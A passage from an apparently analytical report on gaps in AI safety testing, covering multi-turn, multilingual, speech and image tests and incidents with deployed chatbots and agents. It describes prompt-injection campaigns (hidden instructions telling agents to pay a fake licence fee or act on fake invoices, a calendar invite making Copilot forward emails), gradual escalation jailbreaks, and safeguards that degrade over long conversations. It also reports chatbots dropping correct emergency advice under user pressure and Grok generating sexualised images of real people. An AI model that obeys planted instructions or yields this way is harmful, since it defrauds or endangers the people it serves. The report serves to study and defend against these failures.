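GPT-5.5 looks less negligent in the last column. It still suggested support in 71% of the conversations, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 more often missed the distress altogether, and the share of its replies that didn't acknowledge it rose from 1% to 57%. How bad the 3% figure is depends partly on whether one accepts the support workers' standard. The two workers agreed on 15 of 18 cases, and Peart and colleagues used the less demanding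 answer where the workers differed. In another study they cite, three psychiatrists agreed poorly about which chatbot replies were appropriate.

The scoring may also be a little unfair to the models when the signs are spread out, because it covers only the reply to message 21. A model that urged the user to see a doctor after message 16 and didn't repeat the advice would fail. The scripted user ignores any question about how they are feeling. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the extra instructions, filters and memory that a finished chat product may have.

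#### When the user turns help down

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) describes 2,550 conversations in which a scripted user discloses suicidal thoughts, declines each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times, and then changes the subject. When the user had disclosed an intention to act rather than only passive thoughts, chatbots kept recommending help for 1.26 more refusals, and the odds that they would bring it up again after the change of subject were about ten times as high. So the seriousness of an early message can still affect a chatbot's replies many exchanges later.

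Medical chatbots in *SIM-UT* (2026) gave in more easily. In a representative exchange, the chatbot correctly told a simulated patient to seek emergency care, then withdrew the advice after the patient played down the symptom without adding any medical information. As in a jailbreak, the user talks the system out of a safe answer, but here the user has no harmful aim and is the one who gets hurt.

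Simulated patients are a rough substitute for real ones. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) cautions that its simulated users were not calibrated against actual patients. Simulated users may also run out of things to say in a very long conversation. In pilot runs for *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), most simulated conversations had converged by about 15 turns, so the main test stopped at 20. Real conversations can run to thousands of messages over several weeks.

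### Why safeguards might weaken over time

One explanation is gradual escalation, in which the user divides a harmful request into steps that each look acceptable. This fits Wang and colleagues' results. Their gradual attacker obtained partial help more often than full compliance, as one would expect if the model helped with individual steps without detecting the harmful request they formed together. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) found that the rate of unsafe replies rose steadily as a harmful purpose unfolded over a conversation. Standard jailbreak templates were less reliable, barely raising the rate for two Qwen models and lowering it for MiniMax-M3.

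An assistant's earlier concessions may also make later ones more likely, because a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, including its own replies. That would explain why the assistants in Salmani and Lewis's study became less safe even as the user's messages looked more innocent. Researchers could test this directly by replacing the assistant's earlier concessions with refusals and checking whether its next reply became safer.

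#### Instructions lost in a summary

The third mechanism is compaction, which summarises earlier text and can make an agent lose an instruction during a long task. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) examines what happens to "side constraints", instructions that apply throughout a task and govern how it is done. In its opening example, the summary describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and omits the user's constraint.

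Ordinary benchmarks can easily miss instructions lost in compaction, when a summary replaces earlier parts of the conversation. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) forced compaction after 160,000 to 380,000 tokens in models that can handle a million, and their task scores barely changed. But on a programming benchmark, the summaries lost more of the rules with each compaction. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build.

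Agents can also neglect an instruction that is still in their context. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where a summary deletes the instruction. If a summary deletes it, the software can store the instruction separately and put it back each time, as both *Governance Decay* and *Lost in Context Compaction* propose. If the agent overlooks an instruction that is still there, a second copy may not help.

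### The same request in other languages

Gaikwad argues that testers tend to miss harms outside their own language and setting. He ran a small experiment to see whether English tests miss unsafe behaviour in other languages. He machine-translated 100 harmful requests from HarmBench into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then gave the English originals and the translations to Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly downloadable model. Another small model judged the replies.

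The results exclude 25 copyright requests because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba, so it seemed to behave well in Yoruba only because it lacked the ability to comply. None of the other 75 requests drew an unsafe reply in English.

| Language | Unsafe replies, 50 standard requests | Unsafe replies, 25 requests with added context | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
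| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Together, the five languages had 35 unsafe replies out of 375, or 9.3%. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large from English would arise by chance about once in 770 times. His calculation treats all 375 as separate cases, although they are the same 75 requests in five translations, and a request that gets an unsafe reply in Hindi may well get one in Bengali too. But the difference holds up fairly well even when each language is compared with English separately. English and Tagalog differed on five requests, and Tagalog had the unsafe reply each time. If the two languages were equally safe, that would happen only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). For Swahili and Bengali, which each had the unsafe reply on all eight requests where they differed from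 English, the figure is 0.4%.

The judge is a bigger worry because no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies, and some "unsafe" labels may be mistakes in a language that the judge reads badly. The choice of judge greatly affected the results when Nguyen and colleagues tested requests in languages with little training data. Gaikwad suggests reading his figures as a lower bound because machine translation loses slang and local references, but an unreliable judge can err in either direction, so the true figures could also be lower. He calls the experiment an existence proof, which is fair because the results make a language gap in this model likely but don't show how large it is.

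#### Tests built from African experts' queries

A translated American list also covers the same harms as the original. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) instead started from queries that 155 doctors, teachers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts in six African countries had written for an earlier project led by Google. One query is about a belief among young Nigerian smokers that their age protects them from harm.

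GPT-5 turned each query into five to eight rules for how an assistant should behave. Two other models wrote a pair of short conversations, one where the assistant follows the rules and one where it breaks them. Google Translate produced versions in ten African languages. The model being tested has to spot the violations, so the benchmark measures how well it works as a safety filter, not whether it would refuse a harmful request.

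Abdullahi and colleagues tested 15 models, some of them specialised filters and some general-purpose. They scored them with F1, which falls both when a filter misses violations and when it flags innocent conversations:

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + false alarms + missed violations)

A perfect filter scores 100.

| Model | Everything in English | African-language conversation, English rules | Everything in an African language |
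|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.3 70B (general) | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B (filter) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B (filter) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard (filter) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard (filter) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard (filter) | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

PolyGuard was the only model that didn't get worse outside English, but its scores were low. If half the conversations contain violations, as the paired design suggests, a filter that flagged every conversation would score about 67, higher than PolyGuard's score in any column.

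The English conversations in the first column also deal with African situations, and the general models scored 94 to 99 on them. The subject matter therefore caused the models little trouble when they were given the rules in English. Most of their difficulty seems to come from the language or the translation. Abdullahi and colleagues put more emphasis on culture, which may well matter when nobody has written down the relevant rules, but this comparison doesn't show that it does.

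Poor translation could explain part of the drop. Software scored the translations, and four native speakers each checked 20 examples to help set a cut-off score. The filtering left only 98 of 388 Igbo test cases and removed an eleventh language, Tumbuka.

The gap can be much smaller for widely used languages. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, most models gave unsafe replies only slightly more often in Chinese than in English.

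### Images, speech and the finished product

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, tested conversations about pictures, which the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark excludes. They paired 2,000 harmful questions with images and built versions of two, four, six and eight turns. They tested 17 models, all now old.

| Model | 1 turn | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
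| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 35.8% | 46.8% | 49.3% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.5% | 32.2% | 33.9% | 36.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 10.7% | 19.1% | 30.2% | 35.3% | 42.2% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 41.4% | 42.4% | 54.1% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

(The figures are attack success rates.)

The jump from one turn to two exaggerates the effect of conversation, because the longer versions also use jailbreak techniques such as role play. The rise from two turns to eight is a fairer comparison, at 15 percentage points for GPT-4o and 23 for Llama. Even this comparison is biased, because other models wrote the dialogues and the team edited out refusals. The tested models therefore faced a more cooperative history than they might have produced themselves.

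On health, finance and law, the judge marked a reply unsafe if it didn't say that it wasn't professional advice, so some of the successes counted weren't attacks in the usual sense. In finance, every model failed more than 65% of the time. By contrast, attacks involving requests for satire succeeded less often in conversation than as single prompts.

Zhu and colleagues also propose a Safety Index that combines all the lengths into one score. Its main factor weights the success rate at k turns by e⁻ᵏ, because they consider a model that fails early less safe. With lengths of 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns, the first two get about 96% of the weight, so comparing models by the index would show very little about how they behave after eight turns.

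The decline over a conversation isn't inevitable. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) trained small models on multi-turn attacks and reduced attack success on SafeMT at every length.

These results come from conversations that all include an image, so they are better evidence about length than about images. Wang and colleagues tested the medium more directly by turning the same harmful written requests into pictures, speech or video. Most combinations of model and medium had refusal rates of 90 to 99%, much the same as for text. Wang and colleagues didn't try attacks designed for pictures or sound, which might work better.

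#### Speech

The evidence on speech is mixed. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recorded volunteers reading harmful or stereotyped statements in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and added a short written question to each recording. They compared eight models' replies to these prompts with their replies to written versions. Speech produced the most unsafe or borderline replies. Among the openly available models, even adding a silent recording or background noise to a written request generally made the replies worse.

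The spoken version splits the request between a recording and a written question, while the written version keeps it together, so differences in their results may not come from the medium alone. GPT-realtime-2 had the lowest rate of unsafe replies, but in 9.9% of cases its reply was harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Accents mattered less than earlier work with synthetic voices had suggested. For five of the eight models, Savoldi and colleagues found little or no evidence that non-native English speakers got different results.

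*VoxSafeBench* (2026) found that refusal of openly harmful requests stayed high in speech, and rose for the Gemini models. Models did much worse when the warning sign was in the sound rather than the words. For example, GPT-4o-Audio detected other people talking in the background 57.5% of the time but adjusted its reply only 8.3% of the time. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), the difference between speech and text was small and went in opposite directions for Phi4 and Qwen2.

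Converting a written test to speech may reveal fairly little about a strong model. A test designed for speech would include dangers that a transcript leaves out, such as a stranger listening in.

#### ChatGPT and the same model without the app

Researchers usually test a model through its API, the interface that programmers use, while most people use it through an app that adds instructions and filters. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.3 Instant through both the API and the app on 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a bias benchmark, and SafetyBench, a safety benchmark. They ran the tests with and without web search and asked each question three times.

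| Benchmark | API, no search | ChatGPT, no search | API, search | ChatGPT, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, correct answers | 81.9% | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, correct answers | 88.5% | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The differences between the app and the API are small, though search made the model somewhat less accurate in both. On SafetyBench, search also reversed which of the two scored higher, so whether the API result overstates or understates the app's score depends on a setting that the user may control. In up to 21% of cases, three attempts at the same question didn't all give the same answer.

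These tests of judgement have fixed answers and no attacker, so a four-point difference doesn't mean an attack would succeed four points more often. They also cover only one model and the logged-out version of ChatGPT.

### Changing two things at once

Real users don't relax one assumption at a time. A person might speak Swahili to a chatbot for a month, and the risk from the language and the length could add up, multiply or partly cancel. To find out for two assumptions, a researcher needs the failure rate under four conditions: neither change, each change alone, and both. The effects multiply if

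rate with both ÷ rate with neither = (rate with the first ÷ rate with neither) × (rate with the second ÷ rate with neither)

Few studies report results for all four combinations of language (English or another) and length (one turn or several). *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) summarises a 2025 study in which models were about 71% more vulnerable in English after five turns than after one. In other languages, they were up to 195% more vulnerable after several turns than after a single English message. These increases are equivalent to 1.71 and 2.95 times the single-message English rate. If the effects of language and length multiplied exactly, switching language in a single message would raise the rate by a factor of about 1.7 (2.95 ÷ 1.71). The summary doesn't include that figure, and 2.95 is the worst case, so the combined effect could be larger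 or smaller than the separate effects suggest.

Savoldi and colleagues varied language along with medium. Across all their tests, 5.1% of English replies were unsafe, compared with 10.0% in the other four languages, even though all five are widely used European languages with plenty of training data. Speech had the highest rate of unsafe replies of any medium overall, but these averages don't show whether it raises the rate more in Italian than in English.

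In the two studies that compare combinations more directly, the changes didn't compound. Wang and colleagues had an attacker switch between text, images and other media during a conversation. In 24 comparisons with attacks that stayed in text, switching never clearly helped the attacker, and in six it seemed to make attacks less successful. Encarnación and colleagues found something similar for the app and web search. On SafetyBench, moving from the API to ChatGPT lowered the score by 2.6 points, and adding search to the API lowered it by 7.9. If these effects added up, making both changes would have lowered the score by 10.5 points, but it fell by only 4.1.

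Neither study combines the conditions that look most worrying separately, such as a long conversation in a language with little training data. Until someone runs that experiment with all four conditions, a deployer can't calculate the combined risk by multiplying the published figures and would have to test the combination its own users will encounter.

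## Attacks by outsiders on deployed systems

Laboratory tests measure how often attempted attacks succeed. To estimate expected harm, a deployer also needs to know how often outsiders attempt them, which can only be learned from records of the real web and real mailboxes. Researchers and companies published several counts of these attempts in 2026. They found thousands of planted instructions, few of which aimed to steal anything, and very little evidence about whether any of them worked on a real system.

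### Instructions planted on web pages

The largest count of prompt injections on the web covers 1.2 billion addresses. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the matches and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system or another automated visitor. More than half failed, often because they came from tutorials or news articles about prompt injection.

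This left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that read 1,000 randomly chosen pages a day would come across one of these pages roughly every four months.

To study what the instructions were for, the team added about 3,300 more from two services that scan the internet for connected servers.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts (roughly, websites) |
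|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make AI visitors reveal themselves | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override its task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |

(An instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total of 15,387.)

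The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is an instruction for the AI system to return random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class this as offensive, but a website owner who doesn't want AI companies to copy the site may see it as self-defence. Site operators had planted about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Most of the rest were in material other people had posted, such as job adverts.

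Everyone who wrote these instructions is a third party to the person whose agent visits the page, but very few resemble the stranger who wants the company's invoices. Thirteen instructions sought data; nine of them asked for a system's standing instructions and four for secrets. Another 157 tried to get the system to run a command, such as one that deletes a database. Together these make up about 1% of the total.

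To test whether the instructions work, the team also gave 13 models 100 of the pages, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate reached 8% for small models that received the page as plain text, which removes the clues that an instruction was hidden from human readers. It was only 0.2% for models that received the raw page with its technical headers, but about a quarter of those runs failed because the page was too long for some models. In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction and still followed it. A model that only writes summaries can't send money or forward files, so these results don't show how much damage a hijacked agent would do.

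In April 2026, Google published the results of its own search of several Common Crawl snapshots. It searched for popular injection phrases, used a Gemini model to classify the matches, and reviewed the results by hand. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and a small number of attempts at data theft. A few pages carried commands to delete the files on a user's computer, but Google thought the example it examined was unlikely to succeed. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gives no totals, so the number of malicious pages is unknown. Forcepoint, a security company, reported injections on live web pages in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

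Many planted instructions are not new. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages in their sample. Among pages with a copy from a year earlier, about two thirds already contained an instruction at that time. A growth rate can't be calculated from this, because the sample leaves out pages whose instructions were removed before October 2025.

Both searches probably missed some attacks. They relied on known phrases, so they could overlook disguised instructions, and Khodayari and colleagues warn that theirs may miss attacks in languages other than English. Common Crawl also leaves out most pages behind a login, and a hostile site can show its instructions only to AI agents while giving the archive's crawler a harmless page.

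The figure of one page in 124,000 also applies only to agents that visit pages at random. Rates were lower on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that stays on well-known sites should meet fewer planted instructions. However, job listings and shopping sites had higher rates, even among popular domains. Attackers can also draw agents to their pages. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results.

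### Instructions planted in emails

For the company with the email assistant, business email is more relevant than the web. *Microsoft: 10,000 Email Prompt Injections in Four Weeks* (Touil, 2026) reports that Microsoft Defender, which filters email for organisations, caught almost 10,000 attempted prompt injections in four weeks. The filter quarantines these emails so that an assistant never processes them, which means the count includes no successful attacks. It also excludes any injections the filter missed.

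Turning the count into a rate requires the number of emails checked, which is uncertain. Microsoft (2026) reports in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that it screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day, or about 146 billion in four weeks. If the injection filter checked all of them, it caught one injection per 15 million emails. But according to a Microsoft notice to customers, the filter covers only organisations with certain subscriptions, and the 5.2 billion probably includes emails to many other mailboxes. If the covered organisations received 1% of the emails, the rate would be one in 146,000.

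Even a rough count of attacks helps with the invented choice between models A and B. Model B, which resists third parties better, does less harm overall only if the company faces at least 188 third-party attacks a month. Suppose Defender's injection filter covers just 1,000 organisations. Each would then face an average of ten attempts in four weeks. Expected harm would be 220 units for A and 504 for B, so a company that relied on a jailbreak test would have picked the right model. With ten attacks a month, B becomes the better choice only if each successful attack does more than 375 units of harm, instead of the 20 in the example.

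For an average company in late 2026, the number of attacks is a weak reason to test for prompt injection. Better reasons are that one leak could be very expensive and that attacks may become more frequent. The average is also a poor measure of the risk to a company that attackers single out.

A detector can also mistake ordinary phishing for prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) describes a sharp rise, from 9 February 2026, in emails containing invisible characters that researchers had used to hide instructions to AI systems. The rise lasted about three months and came largely from an ordinary phishing campaign, in which the sender used the characters to split words such as "funding" so that email filters wouldn't recognise them. Counting every such email as a prompt injection would have wrongly suggested a wave of attacks on AI systems.

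### Slack AI and Microsoft 365 Copilot

Unlike counts of attacks, case reports show what an attack could do to a particular organisation, but some of the best-known cases are demonstrations by researchers.

Slack AI answers questions using the messages in a company's Slack workspace. In August 2024 the security firm PromptArmor disclosed that an outsider could plant an instruction that would make Slack AI leak tokens, which work like passwords for software, from private channels. Zhang and Jiang list this among real-world incidents, but they describe a weakness and don't name a company that lost anything.

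AgentDojo, a test published two months earlier, already included this kind of attacker, and its strongest attack usually succeeded against GPT-4o in a simulated Slack workspace. Any company building such a product could have taken that result as a warning. But the simulated workspace has its own tools and permissions, so only a test of Slack AI itself could have found this particular leak.

Microsoft 365 Copilot works with a user's email, calendar and documents. In a demonstration that Zhang and Jiang date to January 2024, Zenity Research used a malicious calendar invitation to make Copilot forward sensitive emails to outsiders. If that date is right, AgentDojo didn't exist yet. The older benchmarks ToolEmu and MACHIAVELLI leave out attacks by third parties.

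Zhang and Jiang also compared which kinds of harm to the deployer each benchmark covers. They credit ToolEmu with covering leaked credentials and exposed private data, and AgentDojo with covering leaked credentials only in part. None of the benchmarks they compared covers leaks of commercially sensitive relationships, such as client lists. ToolEmu covers leaked credentials without including anyone who is trying to obtain them, so a company worried about Slack AI would need to check whether a benchmark includes an attacker as well as which harms it covers.

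These cases are also poor evidence about today's products. Microsoft has since added protections to Copilot and says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce the reported behaviour. But Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on". A test result from the day of release can become outdated in either direction, as the developer adds defences and attackers find new methods.

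### A bogus licence fee and a fake invoice

By 2026, criminals were also planting instructions for AI agents. One of the two campaigns Zscaler described targeted coding agents that can read web pages and make payments. The attackers built a site that looked like software documentation. In hidden text, they told visiting agents that fixing an error required a $3 licence key, and explained how to send the money. They also used the site to try to cheat human programmers.

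Mascellino doesn't identify anyone whose agent paid. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The attackers were real, but the only known successes took place in Zscaler's sandbox. The test also doesn't show what share of visits would end in a payment, because that depends on which models people use.

The other campaign impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the fake site as the authoritative one. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake site genuine when they had no trusted reference to the real one. No model was fooled when it had that reference, which a deployer could provide without changing the model.

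By then, AgentDojo had for two years included third parties who try to make an agent send money. But its malicious instructions are generally unrelated to the user's task, so it did not cover the kind of deception used in the fake documentation, which presented the payment as a step towards finishing the task. An agent that has learned to ignore instructions unrelated to its job might still pay.

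An email campaign from October 2026 is closer to the case of the company with the email assistant. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes emails that the security company Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails went mostly to financial controllers and contained invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a cybersecurity company. The fraudsters posed as a founder or chief executive of the recipient's own organisation, invented an earlier email exchange, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. Each email also contained a hidden instruction for AI agents that summarise email or act on it.

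That month, the security company Barracuda also reported phishing emails designed to manipulate both people and AI assistants (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). Such an email can succeed if the employee believes the visible text or if the assistant follows the hidden text.

The combination also makes losses hard to attribute. If an assistant describes a fake invoice as genuine and the financial controller pays it, the company will probably record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud, and nobody may think to check what the assistant wrote. The lack of confirmed victims is therefore weak evidence that such attacks fail.

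AgentDojo and the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied both include hostile emails, but they mainly score what the agent does or writes. Neither includes an employee who reads the agent's summary and decides whether to pay, so neither can measure how often a misleading summary leads to a loss.

### Claude for Chrome and forged clicks

Some attacks on AI products don't involve fooling the model. Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model work in the user's browser, where it can read their Gmail, Google Docs and calendar. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security showed that any other extension in the same browser could make Claude for Chrome read this data (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

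Claude for Chrome has nine built-in tasks, which start when the user clicks. It didn't check whether a click came from a person, so another extension could fake one. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical if the user has allowed the assistant to act without asking, because it then reads the data silently. This was also a demonstration by researchers. A real attacker would supply a browser extension, much like the maker of the email assistant's calendar plug-in.

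Some published benchmarks, such as MCP-SafetyBench, did include software suppliers by then. But a model can pass such a test and still be exposed to the forged click, because the request looks like an ordinary one from its user and nothing in the text shows that the user never clicked.

One way to separate model failures from ordinary software flaws is to ask whether the attack would still work on a model that never obeyed planted text. The Slack AI, Copilot and bogus licence fee attacks would fail against such a model, but the forged click would still work. A model test can't catch that flaw, but a conventional security review of the extension could.

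Constantin discusses this attack with three others from about the same ten days and argues that all four exploit the same flaw. The attacks are alike in that each matters more because the agent has access to private data, but their remedies can differ. The extension needs to verify clicks, and training the model to resist injection wouldn't achieve that.

Another demonstration that month concerned ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder, which organisations use to create their own agents. Researchers warned that attackers could hijack it, starting from a single phishing link, and create malicious agents (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*). A list of harmful prompts doesn't cover an attack that begins when somebody clicks a link, so testers would have to examine the whole product and the people who use it.

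### Why cases can't give a rate

A single leak shows that an attack is possible but not how often it succeeds, because it could have followed ten attempts or ten million. Collecting more cases doesn't reveal the success rate unless someone also counts the failed attempts. Published demonstrations can also omit failures, since researchers can repeat an attack until it works and report only the success.

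None of the published counts covers both attempted and successful attacks on the same deployed systems. Defender's count covers attempts that the filter stopped. Khodayari and colleagues counted planted instructions but not how many agents read them, and their success rates come from a laboratory.

Reporting of attacks is also uneven. Security companies have the best view of attacks because they monitor their customers' traffic, but they also sell protection against what they find. Their figures may still be right. Google also sells security products, yet its staff described most of the injections they found as unsophisticated. The university-linked study by Khodayari and colleagues likewise found data theft to be rare. Victims have reasons to keep quiet, as the British banks did about cash-machine fraud.

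Some victims never learn that they were attacked, so they have nothing to report to an incident database. Microsoft warns that some "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages can bias an assistant's later advice. In its hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks one on a blog post. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends a particular supplier, and the company commits millions to a multi-year contract that looks to it like a normal purchase.

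Public AI incident databases rely mostly on English-language news, as Gaikwad points out, so they are likely to miss an attack reported only in a local Swahili newspaper. The web searches have a similar weakness because they look for known phrases. A low count for Swahili-language sites in either source could mean that attacks there are rare or that the source misses them.

A deployer can get better evidence from its own records of incoming content and the assistant's responses. If the company found n attempted injections and no successes, and the attempts were independent with the same chance of success, the highest success rate reasonably consistent with that record (at 95% confidence) would be

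1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten attempts, this is 26%, so a month without a successful attack would prove very little. For 300 attempts, it is about 1%. At ten attempts a month, the company would need two and a half years to reach 300, and by then it would probably have replaced the model.

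## Cases with no outside attacker: users at risk, bystanders, deployers and insiders

Some of the most serious harms attributed to AI systems involve no outside attacker. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 concern parties that most safety tests leave out: a user in distress, bystanders whose photographs someone else altered, a company that ran its own agent, and an employee who could edit a chatbot's standing instructions.

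After each case it is natural to say that a broader test would have prevented the harm. For that to be true, the test has to reveal the failure, and then someone with power over the product has to act on the result:

chance of prevention = chance that the test reveals the failure × chance that someone acts on it

The first factor depends on how common the failure is and how many trials the testers run. A failure that occurs in half of all trials will almost certainly appear within ten trials, but one that occurs once in 10,000 trials has about a 90% chance of not appearing in a test of 1,000.

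The second factor is harder to estimate. If managers have already heard warnings and launched anyway, one more bad result may not change their minds. Hindsight tends to inflate estimates of both factors, because everyone now knows which failure to look for.

### ChatGPT and a user at risk

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in a California court on 26 August for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, as the first of its kind against the company.

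The parents allege that Adam began by using ChatGPT for homework and came to confide in it. They say the chatbot drew him away from his family, that by January 2025 it was discussing methods of suicide with him, and that by April it was helping him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide in Adam's messages, but that the company never stopped the conversations. They call his death a predictable result of design choices.

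OpenAI disputes this account. In a public summary of its defence, *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), it says the complaint quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, along with what it calls difficult facts about Adam's mental health and circumstances. According to news reports of the court filing, OpenAI also argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use.

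On the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In the company's example, ChatGPT at first correctly recommends a hotline to a suicidal user, but much later in the conversation it might give an answer that its safeguards are meant to prevent.

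Both sides' claims about the chats could therefore be true, because a chatbot could recommend help 100 times and still give a harmful answer later. But OpenAI's statement is about its product in general. It doesn't establish that the safeguards failed in this way with Adam, or that such a failure caused his death.

The litigation has since grown. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that a court had combined a number of mental-health cases about ChatGPT into a single California proceeding, but did not list them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, filed four more suits on 14 October and expected them to join that proceeding. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the same day, as Florida had in June. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims. None of these filings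 establishes what caused Adam's death.

#### Whether a longer test would have helped

Most published safety tests consist of one message and one graded reply, and many are designed around a malicious user. Neither design fits a user whose distress deepens over months.

Testers can simulate such users, as Peart and colleagues did. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health. If safeguards weaken as commonly as OpenAI's description suggests, a few hundred simulated conversations would probably have revealed the weakening. The conduct the Raines allege is much more extreme and may be much rarer. More than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week, so a failure too rare to appear in a test could still affect many of them.

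A test that checks whether the assistant mentions a helpline could give a good mark to a conversation with 100 referrals and one dangerous answer. To catch the pattern in OpenAI's example, the judge would have to grade every reply and give the worst one heavy weight.

It is less clear what OpenAI would have done with a bad result. The company can act quickly on evidence of harm, as it did in the month Adam died, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users too much. But if the parents are right about the 200 flags, OpenAI's software had already detected the danger, and no effective response followed. A simulated conversation with the model alone would not have tested how OpenAI responds to such flags.

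Deciding how to respond is difficult. OpenAI's August post describes a small team that reviews the conversations of users who plan to harm others, but it mentions no such review for users who may harm themselves. OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police because the conversations are so private. Cutting off a conversation could also leave a person in crisis with nobody to talk to. A company can still test its response before release, for example by running simulated crises through the whole monitoring process and checking whether anyone reads the flags.

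Knowing when OpenAI learned that long conversations weaken its safeguards would help show whether Adam's case involved a missing test or a bad decision. The company wrote that it had learned this "over time", but gave no date. If it knew before April 2025, it kept the product in service despite a known weakness, but if it learned afterwards, an earlier test might have made a difference. The state attorneys general allege that whistleblowers and other internal watchdogs gave OpenAI reason to know of dangers in its products, but those claims cover many products and harms. The public evidence doesn't establish what OpenAI knew in time for Adam's case.

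### Grok and the people in the photographs

In the winter of 2025–26, users of the social network X prompted the chatbot Grok to produce enormous numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. The users supplied or selected a photograph and typed a short request. The people pictured took no part in the exchange and often had no connection with the user.

The fullest official account is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law. xAI, which develops Grok, and X Corp., which runs X, belong to the same corporate group. From about April 2025, users could ask an account called @Grok to edit images in a public thread, and anyone who could read the thread could see the result. On 23–24 December, xAI also added an "Edit Image" button to pictures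 on X, including other people's. Within days, users were bypassing the safeguards with harmless-sounding words.

Nobody has an exact count of the images.

| Who counted | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 29 December to 8 January | About 1.8 million sexualised images |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit | 29 December to 8 January | About 3 million sexualised images, including more than 23,000 of children |
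| AI Forensics, a non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | More than half of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire; 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger |
| AI Forensics | 13–14 January | Close to 10% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire |
| X Corp. | Up to 6 March | 126 posts removed after reports from users in Canada |

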